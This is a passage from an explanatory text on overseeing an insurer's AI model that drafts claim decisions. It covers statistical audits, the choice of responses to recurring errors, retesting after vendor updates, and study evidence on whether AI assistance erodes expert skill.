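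The insurer can remedy this by auditing released outputs at random. Software picks the cases, and an auditor decides each one before reading what the model wrote. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. If 1% of all released outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the release error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases (3/300). The limit rises to about 1.6% if she finds one error and about 2.6% if she finds three.

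After a clean audit that puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, an insurer that releases 10,000 outputs a month could still be sending out nearly 100 wrong ones. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%. A rare type of claim also needs its own sample, as it did for the release rule.

Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers focus on cases with warning signs instead of checking a fixed share. This probably finds more errors per hour. But only a random sample can show what the warning signs miss, so the insurer should keep one even if reviewers spend most of their time on suspicious cases. Appeals can't replace the audit, because customers may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

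An audit can also show that a review is not worth its cost. In Lijo's simplified model, q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of missing one, in minutes of later work, and R is the time it takes to repair one. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ and saves c − R minutes each time it does. Checking therefore pays only if:

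q > κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10, the threshold is 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below it, the auditor would need 352 drafts without an error. The formula leaves out any legal duty to review and anything the insurer can't express in minutes, such as a family left without a home.

### Choosing a response to a recurring error

An error recurs if it has the same cause in several cases, even if the letters look different. The insurer has six possible responses:

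| Response | Evidence that calls for it | Speed | Side effects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the case | One confirmed error | Same day | The cause remains, and other customers may have the same error | Any assessor |
| Change the routing | Errors share a feature that software can recognise, and assessors catch them when they look | Hours to days | Assessors have more cases and less time for each | The manager who owns the release rule |
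| Change the prompt | Experts can describe the error, and a new instruction or document fixes it on old claims | Days | Other cases may get worse | The named owner of the prompt |
| Retrain the model | The error persists with clear instructions and the right documents, and experts agree on the answer | Weeks to months | New errors may appear anywhere, and the model may learn the assessors' mistakes | A senior owner outside the team that builds or runs the model |
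| Restrict the use | One type of case keeps failing, or assessors can't spot the errors | Hours | Staff must do that work by hand | The claims manager, then the senior owner if the restriction is permanent |
| Withdraw the system | Errors are serious and widespread, or nobody can tell how far they extend | Minutes to stop, weeks or more to replace | A backlog builds up, and staff may be out of practice | The duty manager can pause it, and the senior owner decides whether it returns |

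The division of authority partly follows *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which always leaves decisions about retraining a model, replacing it or accepting the remaining risk to people who are accountable for the whole system. That paper also recommends practising the shutdown and recording how long it takes. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause a tool. The speeds are rough estimates.

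Suppose the monthly audit finds that seven of 300 payments used the wrong excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. The insurer could proceed as follows:

1. **Correct the cases and look for more.** All seven customers had renewed their policies in the previous two months. The team searches every payment to recently renewed customers and repays anyone it underpaid.
2. **Limit the harm.** The manager sends all claims from such customers to assessors that day. She also plants a few of these errors. If assessors miss most of them, escalation is not enough, and she takes these claims away from the model.
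3. **Find the cause by changing one thing at a time.** Engineers run the seven claims again with the current policy attached, and the model gets all of them right. The software had been retrieving last year's policy.
4. **Choose the least drastic response that removes the cause.** Here that means repairing the retrieval. Retraining would take months and leave the model reading the wrong document. If the model had failed with the right policy in front of it, the team would have tried a clearer instruction next.
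5. **Test the fix on other claims too.** The team runs its fixed set of old claims, including customers who had not renewed.
6. **Keep the extra review until fresh cases show that the fix works.** As with the release rule, 59 cases without an error would be enough to support a 5% limit.

The manager should also decide in advance when to stop changing the prompt and restrict the use instead, for example after two failed changes. Otherwise the team can always argue for one more attempt.

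### When earlier tests stop counting

A test result applies only to the model, instructions, reviewers and mix of cases that were tested. A new prompt can move errors to decisions that nobody reviews, and a retrained model may give nearly every draft a score above the old release threshold. An unannounced vendor update can do either without the insurer knowing that its tests are out of date.

An update can improve the model and still make the review worse. Suppose assessors working alone are wrong on 9.5% of claims and the model on 7.5%, with both wrong on 1.5%. An update cuts the model's errors to 5% but doubles the share of claims that both get wrong, to 3%. The vendor can truthfully advertise an improvement, yet the share of claims that the model gets right and the assessors would get wrong has fallen from 8% to 6.5%. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. They want a new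 audit after any material version change, and admit that this is hardest where vendors update often.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The prompt, a template or the retrieved documents | The fixed set of old claims, the release-rule test, and a larger random audit for the first few weeks |
| The model, through retraining or an update | All of these, plus the paired-error audit, the tests of whether it follows instructions, and planted errors taken from the new model |
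| The review screen, the staff or their workload | Planted errors and second reviews |
| The claims, for example after a new policy goes on sale | The release-rule test and the random audit, on the new claims |

The insurer can catch some silent updates by running the same 50 old claims every week. Some decisions will change from run to run even without an update, so it first has to measure how many. A sudden increase is a reason to call the vendor and pause automatic release.

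The insurer can do all this only if its contract with the vendor allows it. The insurer needs version pinning, which means that the vendor keeps running a named version until an agreed date. It also needs enough notice of changes to finish the retest. Checking 200 drafts for the release rule takes about 67 hours, and a random audit of 300 small payments, at ten minutes each, takes another 50. Two assessors who can each spare a day a week would need more than seven weeks, so 30 days' notice would be too short. The insurer also needs logs that show the input, the output and the exact version for every case.

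Amoei and colleagues would add evidence of the model's known failures and the right to test it in silent mode (on live cases, without anyone acting on the answers). They suggest making the purchase conditional on the failure evidence and log access. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Pinning also has limits, because vendors eventually retire old versions, which may also lack security fixes. Without pinning or notice, the insurer should review more work before releasing it, since it can't know how long its last test will remain valid.

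### Do experts lose their skill?

Even a well-kept record won't help if the assessors can no longer tell a right decision from a wrong one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this risk at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

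The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

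The study randomly assigned AI to particular days, but it could not randomize the earlier and later periods, so something else may have changed between them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

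The data partly support these doubts. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could explain both declines. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, as often happens when an unusually good period ends.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to several letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

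A later trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Their rate without AI was 29.7% before the period of AI use and 30.0% after it. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the true later rate could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss.

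The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is less reassuring for an insurer whose assessors will keep using the model, because they are in a similar position to the Polish endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

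So the evidence for skill loss is weak, and the evidence against it is not much stronger. All of it concerns spotting something on a screen, whereas an assessor has to weigh documents and interpret a policy.

### Training the next reviewers

Automation can also keep people from acquiring the skill in the first place. In an opinion article for Business Today, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG in India argues that claims specialists built their judgement by doing junior work and having their mistakes corrected. Companies often automate that work first, although they need experienced people to oversee the AI. If the insurer employs ten senior assessors who each stay ten years, it has to replace one a year. If training takes five years, at least five people must be in training at any time, and the insurer has to provide work for them to learn from.

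AI might also teach endoscopists. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with detection software had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the AI, but after it was removed, their rate was not significantly higher than before they had used it.

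The proposed remedies have little testing behind them:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular work with the AI switched off | Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, but none of these studies tested whether it preserves skill |
| Separate measures of accuracy with and without AI | These can reveal a decline but don't prevent one |
| A recorded decision before the draft appears | Experiments have measured its effect on accuracy, with mixed results, but not on skill over the years |
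| Rotations into hands-on work, shadow reviews and practice cases with planted errors | The KPMG partner's opinion, without test data |

The insurer can combine the first two with modest extra work. If deciding a refusal from scratch takes 40 minutes and checking a draft takes 20, having assessors decide 30 of the week's 300 refusals unaided would take ten extra hours. Running the model on the same claims in the background would also supply new cases for the paired-error audit. Junior assessors should decide some of the 30, and a senior colleague should decide the same claims separately, then discuss any differences with them. If the juniors' unaided accuracy doesn't improve over a year, the insurer should give them more of this work, even if their reviews of the model's drafts look fine.
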